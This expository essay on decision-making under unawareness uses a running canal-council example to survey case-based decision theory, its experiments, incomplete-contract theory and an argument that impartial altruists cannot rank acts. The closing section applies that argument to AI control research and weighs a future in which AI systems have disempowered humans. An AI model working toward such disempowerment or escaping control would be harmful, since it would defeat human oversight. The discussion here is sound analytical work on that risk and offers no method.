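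This is a sensible way to react to a surprise, and the council doesn't need to have listed the surprise beforehand. But the weights shift only after a canal has lost its traffic. If that canal belongs to another town, the council can still learn from it in time. In 1820, though, no canal near the town has lost its traffic to a railway, so the council would still give nine-tenths of its weight to theories that leave railways out.

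## Similarity: its measurement, its use in forming probabilities, and the experiments

A council that reasons from cases has to decide how closely each past project resembles the one it is considering. When one councillor lowered a single similarity from 0.5 to 0.1, the choice switched from the road to the canal. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms let an observer work out an agent's similarities from its choices, but a council that hasn't chosen yet needs another source for them.

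### Features and distances

One way to measure similarity is to give each characteristic its own dimension and use closeness in the resulting space. A ten-mile canal is then more like a twelve-mile canal than a forty-mile one. Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson (2015), in *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making*, summarize evidence that people's judgements of similarity don't behave like distances. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but someone who calls domestic cats very similar to tigers may not call tigers very similar to domestic cats.

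In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people compare features instead. If *A* is the set of features of *a*, and *B* the set of features of *b*, then:

s(*a*, *b*) = *θ*f(*A* and *B*) − *β*f(*A* but not *B*) − *γ*f(*B* but not *A*)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, and *θ*, *β* and *γ* are positive weights. Suppose f counts features, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The planned canal and an old river improvement share two features, a long loan and coal traffic. The canal has three features of its own and the river has one. The similarity of the canal to the river is 2 − 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while the similarity of the river to the canal is 2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. The order matters because the canal has more features of its own, and these get a larger weight when the canal comes first.

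Distance models have some evidence in their favour too. Roger Shepard, another psychologist, studied how people extend what they have learned about one thing to others, and concluded in 1987 that similarity falls exponentially with distance. Pape and Kurtz (2013), in *Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory*, write this as:

s(*p*, *q*) = e<sup>−*d*</sup>, where *d* = √(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>)²)

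The weight *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the attention a person pays to characteristic *i*. Similarity is 1 at distance 0, about 0.37 at distance 1 and about 0.14 at distance 2, so each further step reduces it by about 63%. If every past case moved one step further away, the ratios between the similarities would not change, and neither would a prediction that averages past results. In 2008, Antoine Billot, Gilboa and Schmeidler used a condition of this kind to derive the exponential form from axioms. The condition simplifies the mathematics, but it would leave the council just as confident with only remote cases as with close ones.

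### Estimating similarity from data

Gilboa, Offer Lieberman and Schmeidler suggested in 2006 that statisticians could estimate similarity by finding the weights with which past cases best predict one another. Suppose one canal on flat ground was worth 8 to its town, a canal in hilly country was worth −2, and a third, on flat ground, was worth 6. To predict the third from the other two, we give the flat canal a weight of 1 and the hilly one a weight of *s*:

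(8 − 2*s*) / (1 + *s*) = 6

The prediction is exactly right when *s* is 0.25, so a canal on different ground should count a quarter as much as one on the same ground. With a longer record, no single weight would fit every case, so the statistician would choose the weight that gives the smallest errors.

Pape and Kurtz report that Gabrielle Gayer, Gilboa and Lieberman applied this method to actual rents and sale prices in a 2007 study. They found that similarity to other homes explained rents better than general rules did, while rules were better at explaining sale prices.

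No canal in the council's records had a railway beside it. A characteristic that is the same in every case adds nothing to the distances between cases, so the council can't use the data to estimate how much weight to give it.

### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the early 1970s that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing unless we specify in what respect, because any two things have something in common. Counting shared properties doesn't help if belonging to any given set counts as a property. For example, a canal, a river, a road, a railway and a plum pudding form 2⁵ = 32 sets. Any two of the five belong together to exactly 2³ = 8 of these sets, so by this count the canal is as similar to the pudding as to the river.

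Tversky's theory avoids this result because f gives weight only to features that people find prominent. But prominence depends on what else is being compared. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. They chose Sweden most often when the others were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary most often when the others were Sweden and Norway. This supports Goodman's view that similarity is not just a relation between two things. It also means that the council's similarities might change if somebody mentioned railways, because the features that a canal and a river share are more prominent when the list includes a railway.

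Another reply is that people don't choose respects arbitrarily. W. V. Quine suggested that natural selection had shaped our sense of similarity, since animals that grouped foods badly tended to die before reproducing. Psychologists have also found regularities in how people pick respects when they compare things. But natural selection gives us little reason to trust people's judgements of similarity about things like thirty-year loans, even if it is a good reason to trust their judgements about food.

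Gilboa and Schmeidler can also reply that similarity in their theory describes how an agent weighs past cases and need not be a fact about the world. But the council can't work out from this which weights to use.

The council no longer needs a list of states, but it does need a list of the respects in which projects can be similar, and that list can also be incomplete. It is somewhat easier to write, because a respect can be much vaguer than a state. The old councillor could connect the canal with the failed river improvement just by noticing that both projects put borrowed money into something that can't be moved, without any idea of what might ruin the canal.

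### Probabilities from similar cases

Similarity can also supply the probabilities that expected utility needs. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, start from the beliefs that an agent would form from different sets of cases. Under their main condition, if the council would assign a probability of 0.9 given only the records from the north, and 0.6 given only those from the south, it must assign a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 given the pooled records.

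If the order of the cases doesn't matter either, then under a minor technical condition the agent's beliefs must follow the formula:

P(*E*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s*<sub>*i*</sub>P<sub>*i*</sub>(*E*) / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s*<sub>*i*</sub>

P<sub>*i*</sub>(*E*) is the probability the agent would give *E* based on case *i* alone, and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is that case's similarity to the present problem. The theorem needs at least three states, because with only two the pooling condition is too weak to determine the weights. Wang (2019), in a comment also called *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, extends the theorem to different cases that lead to the same beliefs.

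The council's three canals had similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The first two succeeded and the third failed. If each case counts only as evidence for its own result, the probability that a new canal will succeed is:

(0.8 + 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 1.3/1.5 ≈ 0.87

The plain frequency of success is 2/3, but the failure was in the least similar town. If success is worth 10 and failure −6, the canal's expected utility is about 7.9 when the cases are weighted by similarity. Weighting cases this way is a better source for a probability than making one up.

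This formula leaves the value of an act with no cases undefined, because both sums are zero, whereas case-based decision theory gives the act a score of zero. If each case supports only its own result, a result that has never occurred gets a probability of zero. Even if the council added "a railway takes the traffic" to its list, the formula would treat it as a null event until a railway had taken some other canal's traffic.

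The pooling condition also rules out some ordinary learning. Suppose a Bayesian initially considers every success rate for canals equally likely. The Bayesian's probability that the next canal succeeds is 2/3 after one success in one attempt and 3/4 after two successes in two attempts. Each success alone leads to 2/3, so the pooling condition would require 2/3 for both together. An agent who follows the formula therefore doesn't become more confident as consistent evidence builds up, as the Bayesian does. *Multiple Priors as Similarity Weighted Frequencies* applies a version of the condition to an agent with a set of priors, which allows for more doubt when there are few past cases.

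### Building states from cases

The formula for similarity-weighted frequencies assigns probabilities to states that are already on the list. In the preliminary draft *Data, Cases and States*, Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2024) try to derive the list itself from the data. Each case records an act, its result and the circumstances, such as whether trade was growing. These circumstances take the place of states. If nobody has tried an act in some recorded circumstance, the agent predicts its result from the observed combinations of act and circumstance that seem most relevant. Several may seem equally relevant, so the agent can end up with a set of predictions.

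The agent also allows for circumstances that nobody has recorded, and gives them a weight *w*. When every recorded combination of act and circumstance has a single known result, the value of an act is:

V = (1 − *w*) × (average result over recorded circumstances) + *w* × [*α* × (best result) + (1 − *α*) × (worst result)]

Here *α* measures the agent's optimism. In the simplest version, the best and worst results are the best and worst that the same act has ever produced. Eichberger and Guerdjikova suggest setting *w* to *k*/(*N* + *k*), where *k* is the number of different circumstances on record and *N* is the number of cases.

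Suppose the council has records of *N* projects, in which trade grew 60% of the time, canals were worth 10 or −6 and roads were always worth 2. If the council is completely pessimistic, so that *α* is 0, the canal is worth 3.6 − 9.6*w*:

| Number of cases | *w* | Canal | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 2 |

The council improves the road when it has five cases and digs the canal when it has thirty, so the number of cases affects how cautious it is, as it should. If a thirty-first case involved some new circumstance, *w* would rise from 2/32 to 3/34, and the council would expect more surprises. This is more sensible than Vierø's model, in which each discovery makes the agent expect fewer.

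However, this has the same flaw as penalizing each act by its own worst listed result, since the road has no penalty only because the records contain no bad roads. Eichberger and Guerdjikova also leave new results out of the model, so an unrecorded circumstance can't give the canal a value of −10 if no canal has ever done worse than −6.

Data can sometimes show that a distinction is missing. Suppose someone bets on drawing a yellow cube from an urn, but the records list only colours. The bet will win on some yellow draws and lose on others, which is a reason to look for a second characteristic. Similarly, if some canals had stood idle while trade grew, the council could have asked what set them apart. But before railways, growing trade had filled every canal in the council's records, so there was no inconsistency to explain.

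An agent can recover the full list of states that expected utility requires, but only under strict conditions. The recorded circumstances must match the true states, with none missing or redundant. Every act must have been tried in every circumstance, and must always have had the same result there. If so, *w* shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, and the agent comes to maximize expected utility with probabilities taken from the record. Eichberger and Guerdjikova accept that few decisions meet these conditions. Using this procedure in 1820, the council would have arrived at its original two states and grown more confident that there were no others.

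### Experiments in which people cannot list the states

Grosskopf and colleagues tested whether people choose as case-based decision theory predicts when they know very little about what determines the results. Students at Texas A&M University played a monopolist choosing whether to produce 50, 100, 150 or 200 units in each of 30 unrelated markets. For each market, the students saw four past scenarios, one for each output level, and each scenario listed the profit and five market conditions such as wind and humidity. Coloured symbols stood for the levels of these conditions, so the natural way to compare two markets was to count matching symbols.

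In one market, the scenarios looked like this:

| Scenario | Symbols matching the current market | Profit | Profit × share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 2,380 | 1,428 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 3,880 | 2,328 |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 5,580 | 1,116 |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 4,240 | 848 |

A case-based decision-maker copies scenario 2 and produces 100 units. Someone who just looks for the highest profit copies scenario 3 and produces 150.

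The experiment had a two-by-two design with 133 participants. Some saw the current market's conditions and some didn't, and some learned their profit after every market while others had to wait until the end. Only those who saw the current conditions could judge similarity. The table shows the share of them whose choices each rule predicted better than chance, meaning in more than 7 markets, and in more than 15 markets:

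| Rule | Immediate feedback (39 people): more than 7 | More than 15 | Delayed feedback (33 people): more than 7 | More than 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based | 79% | 26% | 97% | 39% |
| Highest profit | 87% | 21% | 61% | 9% |

The case-based rule was clearly better than the highest-profit rule with delayed feedback, and about equally good with immediate feedback. Even in the better condition, the case-based rule was right in more than half of the markets for only 13 of the 33 people.

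The result with delayed feedback also bears on whether people add up past results or average them. Each option had only one past case, so its similarity-weighted average was just that case's profit, and the averaging version of the theory made the same predictions as the highest-profit rule. The evidence therefore favours adding, but it can't distinguish adding from the simpler rule of copying the most similar profitable scenario and using profit only to break ties, because the two gave the same predictions in all but three markets.

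In every market, profits depended on either the number of potential buyers or the price of petrol, and the students never learned that these conditions existed. This makes their task more like the council's than an ordinary gamble is. But the experiment measured how well the theory predicted choices, not whether choosing by similarity protects people against influences they don't know about.

In *Experimental evidence on case-based decision theory*, Ossadnik, Wilmsmann and Niemann (2013) compared the case-based theory with three rules that don't use probabilities: *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst payoff is highest, *maximax*, which picks the option with the highest possible payoff, and the *pessimism-optimism* rule, Hurwicz's compromise between the two. Participants chose repeatedly, without knowing the possible results or their probabilities, in a task involving urns with unknown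 proportions of coloured and numbered balls.

They also tested reinforcement learning, in which people become more likely to repeat choices that have had good results. Case-based theory explained the choices better than any of these. But Radoc (2025) points out in *Colour-coded decisions* that the people who chose by cases earned less than those who followed maximin, maximax or the pessimism-optimism rule. The experiment therefore supports the theory as a description of behaviour, but the lower earnings give the council a reason to hesitate before following it.

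Both experiments had to assume a particular similarity function, and a wrong assumption could make the theory look worse than it is. *Making case-based decision theory directly observable* (Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by measuring the theory's components from choices, without assuming a formula for them. In its two experiments, participants chose between imaginary Dutch real-estate investments without knowing how likely prices were to rise. Their choices fitted the theory's predictions, except that what they remembered about one property affected how they used information about an unrelated one. The theory treats cases as separate pieces of evidence and adds them up. This failure is more serious than a badly chosen similarity function, because no set of fixed weights can repair it.

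### Experiments in which people could list the states

Pape and Kurtz wrote a program that chooses by case-based decision theory and compared its mistakes with those people had made in two earlier classification experiments. People in such experiments see eight objects that differ in three characteristics, such as shape, colour and size. They sort each object into one of two categories and learn whether they were right. Some rules are easy, such as those that depend only on shape, and others depend on all three characteristics. A participant could in principle list every possible rule, since there are only 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort eight objects into two categories.

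The program matched the broad pattern of which rules people found hard and how fast they learned them. With a perfect memory it learned much too quickly and made no mistakes after the first sixteen trials, so Pape and Kurtz had it recall each past case with a probability of only 0.6 or 0.7. Aspiration levels of 0.80 for one experiment and 0.85 for the other fit best, as if people were aiming to get 80 to 85% of their answers right. Nobody asked the participants what they were aiming for, so these figures describe only the best-fitting program.

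Similarity also had to fall with distance for the program to fit people's results, because every rule was equally hard for a program that treated all different objects as equally unlike. Two other decreasing functions did about as well as the exponential. When the characteristics were easy to tell apart, the program fitted people better if it learned which ones to pay attention to. Adding up past results again did better than averaging them, since the averaging program sometimes got stuck putting every object in the same category. ALCOVE, a leading psychological model of classification, fitted better than the case-based program, with average squared errors of 0.06 and 0.10 for the two experiments, against 0.17 in both for the case-based program.

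Radoc, Sugden and Turocy (2019), in *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions*, looked for case-based reasoning in a problem that expected utility handles easily. Their 226 participants saw sample draws from a blue board and a yellow board. Each board had 100 boxes, of which either 10 or 30 held a £20 prize. Participants knew this and knew how the boards were related. In one group the boards had the same winning boxes, in another one board had 30 prizes and the other had 10, and in a third the boards were independent. After seeing five draws from each board, participants named the lowest price at which they would sell a chance to play one of them.

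When the boards have the same winning boxes, a win on either is equally good evidence about both. Someone who reasons from cases should still give more weight to wins on the board they have been offered, because the shared colour makes those cases more similar to the current one. Among people who had seen the same total number of wins, Radoc and colleagues found no significant effect of which board the wins came from.

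The group with one good and one bad board set stranger prices. The offered board had a 94% chance of being the good one after two wins on it and none on the other, and only a 6% chance after the reverse. Yet the median price was £5 in the first case and £6 in the second. Bayesian and case-based reasoning both predict a higher price in the first case, although only 11 and 9 people were in these cases. When Radoc and colleagues asked people how good their chances of winning were, the answers did move in the right direction. The researchers suspect that combining negative correlation with naming a price was too hard.

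They also mention an experiment by Gary Charness and Dan Levin that points the other way. After a win from one urn, switching to the other was the better choice, but people tended to stay with the urn that had just paid, even though they knew enough to calculate the better choice. Case-based decision theory predicts this if winning is above their aspiration level.

Radoc later made the similarity cue irrelevant. The 176 participants saw ten draws from a single cage of 100 balls, some worth £20 and the rest nothing. Five draws counted for a blue ticket and five for a yellow one. Participants didn't know how many balls were winners, but the number had to be between 0 and 100, so they faced ambiguity, not unawareness. They then put a price on one ticket. A Bayesian would ignore its colour, while someone who used colour to judge similarity would pay more for a ticket of the colour that had won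 more often.

Prices generally rose with the total number of wins, as they would for a Bayesian. But when yellow had won more often than blue, people valued blue tickets at £5.42 on average and yellow ones at £4.16. They seem to have thought that blue was due for a win, which is the *gambler's fallacy*. When blue had won more often, they valued yellow tickets more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Radoc concludes that case-based decision theory does not apply in simple settings where the similarity cue is uninformative. Gilboa and Schmeidler never recommended the theory for such settings, so the result does little to weaken their claims about harder ones. It does show that people can notice a resemblance, remember the cases and still draw the opposite conclusion from the one the formula predicts.

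## Contracts when the parties cannot foresee everything

The council can't dig a canal alone. It needs lenders and a contractor, and has to agree with them on terms that will last for decades. If nobody involved has thought of railways, no clause in the loan agreement will cover them.

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if its terms depend less on how the world turns out than the parties would have liked. A standard explanation for such contracts is that the parties did not foresee every contingency. Suppose Hart had signed a contract with a builder for his house before the city forbade the planned driveway. The contract would have no price for a driveway somewhere else, and a builder already on the site could charge far more for the change than one competing for the job.

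Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant with a long-term contract to buy coal from the mine next door. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter. The contract doesn't cover ash, so the mine's owner may supply coal that is cheap to dig but expensive to burn, and can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. This is called *hold-up*. A plant owner who expects it may build somewhere less convenient, or may buy the mine in advance, because the owner of an asset decides whatever the contracts leave open.

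Dekel and colleagues point out that short contracts have an advantage because the near future is easier to foresee. Treating unforeseen events as having probability zero would not explain how people choose between long and short contracts. If people gave every distant surprise a probability of zero, they would see no harm in leaving surprises out of a contract, so they would not see this advantage in a five-year loan over a thirty-year one.

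Unforeseen events can't fully explain why contracts are incomplete. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, note that contracts often leave out events that the parties could foresee and describe. They suggest that a clause about one event can make negotiation harder when a different event occurs, because the clause gives the parties another reference point to argue from.

### Writing the contract in payoffs

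Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that being unable to describe the future need not make a contract any worse. Their argument has four premises:

1. The parties ultimately care only about their payoffs.
2. Before signing, they can list the payoffs they might receive and give them probabilities, even if they can't describe the events or goods that would produce them.
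3. Later, both parties see what has happened and can describe their options, and a court can check whether any given option is feasible.
4. The contract can include a procedure that makes it unprofitable to lie about payoffs.

If all four hold, the parties can specify payoffs now and fill in the physical details later. Under some further conditions, they do as well as if they could have described everything at the start. Economists call this the *irrelevance theorem*.

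The fourth premise is the least obvious. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, explains it with a simple procedure that we can apply to the canal. Suppose the council orders a pumping engine, and neither the council nor the engineer can yet describe its design. They agree on this price:

price = (value of the engine to the town) + (engineer's cost) − 7

If the engine turns out to be worth 10 and cost 4, the price is 7. If the engineer can raise the value to 13 by spending 2 on research, the price rises by 3, so the research is worth doing. If the town helps make the engine cheaper to build, the price falls by the whole saving.

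The council could now try to lower the price to 3 by claiming that the engine is worth only 6. The engineer can challenge this claim:

1. The council pays the engineer a fine.
2. The engineer lets the council choose between buying the engine for 8 and buying nothing.
3. If the council buys, the challenge succeeds, because nobody would pay 8 for an engine worth 6.
4. If the council buys nothing, the challenge fails and the engineer pays twice the fine to a third party.

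The engine is really worth 10, so the council would rather buy it for 8 than go without. Buying would expose the lie, and if the fine is large enough, the council does better by telling the truth. The engineer's claim about the cost can be challenged in a similar way.

In Maskin and Tirole's full version, the parties list their options only after they learn what they are. The contract can therefore cover a machine that nobody had invented when they signed, which the menus in Kreps's theory could not include.

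### Conditions and objections

The theorem does not apply if a good contract would have to distinguish between situations in which the parties' preferences are the same. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, a widget comes out blue if the worker has made an effort and red if not. Nobody cares about the colour, but parties who foresaw it could pay the worker only for blue widgets. If they did not foresee it, asking about payoffs afterwards would not help, because the colour doesn't affect payoffs.

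The parties must also keep to the procedure. When a challenge fails, the council and the engineer would both rather split the double fine than give it to an outsider. But if the council expects a share, it may make a valid challenge fail. Maskin and Tirole argue that parties could bind themselves not to renegotiate, for example by registering the contract publicly.

Otherwise, the procedure can still work if the parties dislike risk. The engineer and the council could replace the double fine with a coin toss for a very large sum. The toss is worth nothing on average to a council that doesn't mind risk, so the council has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. An engineer who dislikes risk will still avoid false challenges.

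In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Hart and John Moore reply with a model in which the parties don't mind risk, can't use third parties and can always renegotiate. In that model, contracts remain incomplete. Hart later admitted he was not very comfortable with these assumptions. His stronger objection to Maskin and Tirole is that he knows of no real contract that uses a procedure like theirs, though he thinks fully rational people would have adopted one.

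Maskin and Tirole are criticizing models in which people can't describe the future but foresee hold-up well enough to invest less because of it. Tirole (1999) describes this as a tension between assuming that people are rational and assuming that contracts are costly to write. The argument seems right as a criticism of those models, though Maskin and Tirole do not claim that their procedures are realistic.

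The argument is much less convincing for the railway, because people who can't foresee an event may not foresee its payoffs either. The council's table lists payoffs of 10, −6 and 2, but not the −10 that a railway would bring. A formula like the one for the engine could still divide a loss of any size, but the council would need to know how likely such a loss was to decide whether to sign. Maskin concedes that people may not be able to forecast their payoffs as the argument requires.

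The theorem also assumes that after a surprise both parties know exactly what everything is worth, and that each correctly predicts how the other will respond. Frydlinger and Hart (2024), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, assume instead that the parties disagree about what is fair. In their main example, hospital doctors under contract to a health authority unexpectedly have to treat more patients. Suppose extra staff would be worth 10 to the doctors and cost the authority 8. The authority thinks it owes nothing, while the doctors feel entitled to the staff and won't pay for them, so no one is hired. If the doctors retaliate with worse service that costs the authority 5, the total loss is 7, because the parties also miss the gain of 2 from hiring.

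Frydlinger and Hart recommend that contracts include principles such as loyalty and equity, so that each side gives more weight to the other's interests when something unexpected happens. They assume this effect in their model and support the assumption with cases in which such contracts succeeded. A council and its lenders could adopt these principles without listing any contingencies. The principles might help them share the loss if a canal went unused, but would not help them decide whether to dig it.

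### When one side has thought of more

In the example so far, neither party foresaw the event, but the lenders might know about colliery railways when the council doesn't. The economist Emel Filiz-Ozbay analysed a similar problem in 2012, in which an insurer has thought of more contingencies than the customer and chooses which ones to mention in the policy. The insurer may gain by leaving some out. A customer who reads about a new contingency has to decide how likely it is, and Filiz-Ozbay assumes the customer will form beliefs under which the insurer's offer makes sense.

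Hiding a possibility differs from hiding a fact. A buyer who knows that a building site might contain an unexploded bomb can ask the seller about it, and will be suspicious if the seller doesn't answer. But a buyer who has never thought of bombs can't ask about them, as Pram and Schipper (2025) point out in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*.

One of their examples shows why people might keep quiet. Suppose a council is selling a strip of flat land to the higher of two bidders, who will pay the lower bid. The land is worth 2 to the first bidder. The second bidder thinks it is worth 1, but would value it at 3 if they realized it could carry a railway. The first bidder already knows this.

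| | First bidder stays silent | First bidder mentions railways |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 2 and 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Winner | First bidder | Second bidder |
| Price | 1 | 2 |
| First bidder's gain | 1 | 0 |
| Value of the land to the winner | 2 | 3 |

Mentioning railways would lead to better use of the land, but it would cost the first bidder 1. The second bidder has not thought of railways, so the first bidder's silence about them seems normal.

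Someone who suspects that they are missing something can think harder before signing. In a 2009 paper, Tirole treated such thinking as an investment. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the canal's design has a serious flaw. If the council discovers the flaw after signing, changing the plans wastes 2, and the contractor demands a further 8 to agree to the change. An enquiry certain to find any flaw before signing would save the council 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 on average. But the contractor would gain the 8 that the council loses, so the enquiry would save the two of them together only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average.

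If the enquiry costs 1 and the contract price is fixed, the council will pay for it, even though this leaves the two parties worse off overall. So contracts can be *too* complete, because people spend effort protecting themselves from hold-up. The calculation assumes that the council knows how likely a flaw is and how the bargaining will go if one appears. This assumption is much more reasonable for canals, whose design flaws engineers have seen before, than for the first railway.

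### Paying people to speak up

Pram and Schipper try to make it worthwhile for people to share what they have thought of. They are motivated partly by a proposal from US government agencies, including the Department of Defense and NASA, to ban *reverse auctions* for complex construction work. In a reverse auction, sellers compete to offer the lowest price. Critics argue that auctions for such projects discourage buyers and sellers from sharing their expertise.

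In Pram and Schipper's method, a mediator collects detailed bids, tells everyone which items appear in any of them, and asks for revised bids that cover the whole list. The mediator repeats this until nobody has anything to add, and only then chooses the outcome and sets the payments.

Here is their example with the items renamed for a canal. Contractor 1 has not thought of lining the canal with clay, and contractor 2 has not thought of the tunnel. Suppose that contractor 2, once aware of the tunnel, puts its cost at 10:

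| Item | Contractor 1, first bid | Contractor 2, first bid | Contractor 1, revised | Contractor 2, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 23 | not listed | 23 | 10 |
| Locks | 41 | 38 | 41 | 38 |
| Clay lining | not listed | 29 | 16 | 29 |
| Total | 64 | 67 | 80 | 77 |

Contractor 2 is cheaper once both have priced the whole job, although contractor 1 looked cheaper at first. The council hires contractor 2 and pays 80, the second-lowest bid. The winner's payment does not depend on its own bid, so contractors gain nothing by exaggerating their costs.

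This payment rule doesn't give contractors a reason to mention items that their rivals have missed, so the council also pays a reward. It goes to the first contractor to submit a bid covering every item on the final list, even if that contractor doesn't win the job. If contractors tie for first, no one receives it. In Pram and Schipper's general method, the reward depends on how much the new possibilities could affect the participants' total welfare, and the other participants share its cost. In the procurement auction, the buyer pays it.

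In the canal example nobody earns the reward, because each contractor's first bid left something out. Contractor 1 could not have anticipated this because it didn't know there was a third item. Pram and Schipper's proof that honesty is the best policy relies on people considering, at each stage, only the possibilities they are aware of, and choosing again when they learn of new ones. A contractor who suspected that rivals had thought of more might see less chance of a reward. Pram and Schipper acknowledge a related problem with their general method, that people who suspect they are unaware of something may be reluctant to take part, for fear of having to pay towards someone else's reward.

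The council can promise to choose whatever is best for the participants as a group, given everything that emerges, but not a particular outcome, since it may not have thought of the best one yet. Pram and Schipper think a court could check afterwards whether the council kept its promise.

Unlike Maskin and Tirole's procedure, this one doesn't require anyone to assign probabilities to payoffs before signing. Pram and Schipper (2025) stress in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, a shorter version of the paper, that their results hold for any distribution of beliefs and awareness. But they assume that people know what a new possibility is worth to them as soon as they hear of it. An experienced contractor can probably price a clay lining, but few people in 1820 could have said what a railway would cost or how much traffic it would take from a canal.

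The method also can't reveal a possibility that no participant has thought of. If one bidder had worked on a colliery railway, the council might hear about railways before it borrowed the money. Otherwise, the contractors could agree on a complete list of the canal's costs without anyone mentioning a railway.

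## Whether unawareness leaves altruists with no reason to prefer any act

The council, its lenders and its contractors care about one district over a few decades. Impartial altruists try to give weight to everyone their choices might affect, however distant in space or time. Many of them belong to the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that impartial altruists have no reason based on the impartial good to choose one strategy over another.

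### The argument

DiGiovanni says that someone *c-prefers* act A to act B if they prefer it because of an impartial altruistic comparison of the possible consequences. The argument has three premises:

- *Normative*: to justify c-preferring A, it is not enough that A seems good as a rule of thumb. We must in some sense "expect" that, if we could add up all the possible consequences of both acts, we would give A the higher expected value.
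- *Conceptual*: if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting A to come out higher than B, lower or equal. We should then neither assign precise expected values nor force ourselves to make a best guess.
- *Empirical*: because of unawareness, if nothing else, our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in c-preferring any act to any other. People can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

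DiGiovanni counts people as unaware of a possibility if they have never thought of it or know it only under a vague description, such as "somebody finds a cheaper way to move goods".

In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a similar predicament, *complex cluelessness*, in which someone has reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be much better than those of another, reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two. DiGiovanni regards unawareness as a major source of this predicament but distinguishes between them. A person with a full list of outcomes might still be clueless because the evidence about their probabilities conflicts, whereas an unaware person has not even specified the outcomes they need to weigh. One can also think that unawareness calls for changes to standard decision theory without thinking it makes anyone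 clueless.

### An interval in place of a number

To compare acts under unawareness, DiGiovanni proposes *unawareness-inclusive expected value* (UEV). The procedure has four steps:

1. List the possibilities you can think of, and add a catch-all for the rest.
2. Divide each one into more specific versions.
3. Give each version a value, and adopt a set of probability distributions over the versions, because the evidence does not support a single one.
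4. Calculate the act's expected value under every distribution in the set.

Suppose the council thinks there is a 0.2 chance that somebody finds a new way to move goods. The new way might be a railway, which would make the canal worth −10, or a better barge, which would make it worth 15. If nobody finds one, the canal is worth 3.6 as before. The road is worth 2 in every case.

| Weight on railway | Weight on better barge | Canal's value if a new way appears | Canal's expected value |
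|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −5 | 1.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 4.88 |

The canal's UEV runs from 1.88 to 4.88. For DiGiovanni, as for Bewley, one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution. The canal and the road are therefore incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the road would make it better than the canal, but they would still be incomparable if the road's value rose to 2.05.

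Two acts can have overlapping intervals and still be comparable. If a landowner offered the town a gift worth 1 for digging, the canal's interval would become 2.88 to 5.88, which overlaps the old one. Digging with the gift is still better than digging without it, because it is worth 1 more under every distribution.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons to expect very wide intervals when all distant consequences count. First, the possibilities people have thought of may be a biased sample. Someone who likes to take action may think more readily of ways acting would help, and nobody knows how much such biases distort the list, or in which direction. Second, dividing the future into finer categories soon becomes unmanageable because the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features, so people have to stop while the categories are still vague.

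### The case study

DiGiovanni applies the method to research on *AI control*, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if their goals conflict with ours. The model has four long-run futures. In three of them, civilization from Earth settles permanently on someone's values and then colonizes space. The fourth is a catch-all. The research changes the probability of each future by an amount within these ranges:

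| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Values of AI systems that have disempowered humans | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Values of fairly benevolent humans | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Values of fairly malevolent humans | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The value of the research, compared with doing nothing, is the sum of each change multiplied by the value of that future. In one calculation, the research makes the AI future 0.02 less likely, the benevolent one 0.01 more likely, the malevolent one 0.001 more likely and the catch-all 0.009 more likely. The four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, so the result is:

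(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = 0.0058

DiGiovanni then changes some of the numbers, staying within the ranges, and does the same with two other starting points:

| What changes | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| The benevolent future is worth 0.2 instead of 2 | 0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research makes the AI future 0.005 more likely instead of 0.005 less likely, and the catch-all correspondingly less likely | 0.0005 | −0.0045 |
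| Most of the probability that would have gone to the benevolent future goes to the catch-all | 0.0010 | −0.0003 |

The first row shows a failure of what DiGiovanni calls *outcome robustness*, since it is unclear how much better the intended future is. The other rows show failures of *implementation robustness*, since the research may not bring about that future. For example, AI companies might become complacent, or the research might affect the chance of a war.

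In the first calculation, the research does good only if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the AI future. The threshold is that high because only half of the probability taken from the AI future goes to benevolent humans. A reader who thinks the research would send them a larger share can dispute that figure.

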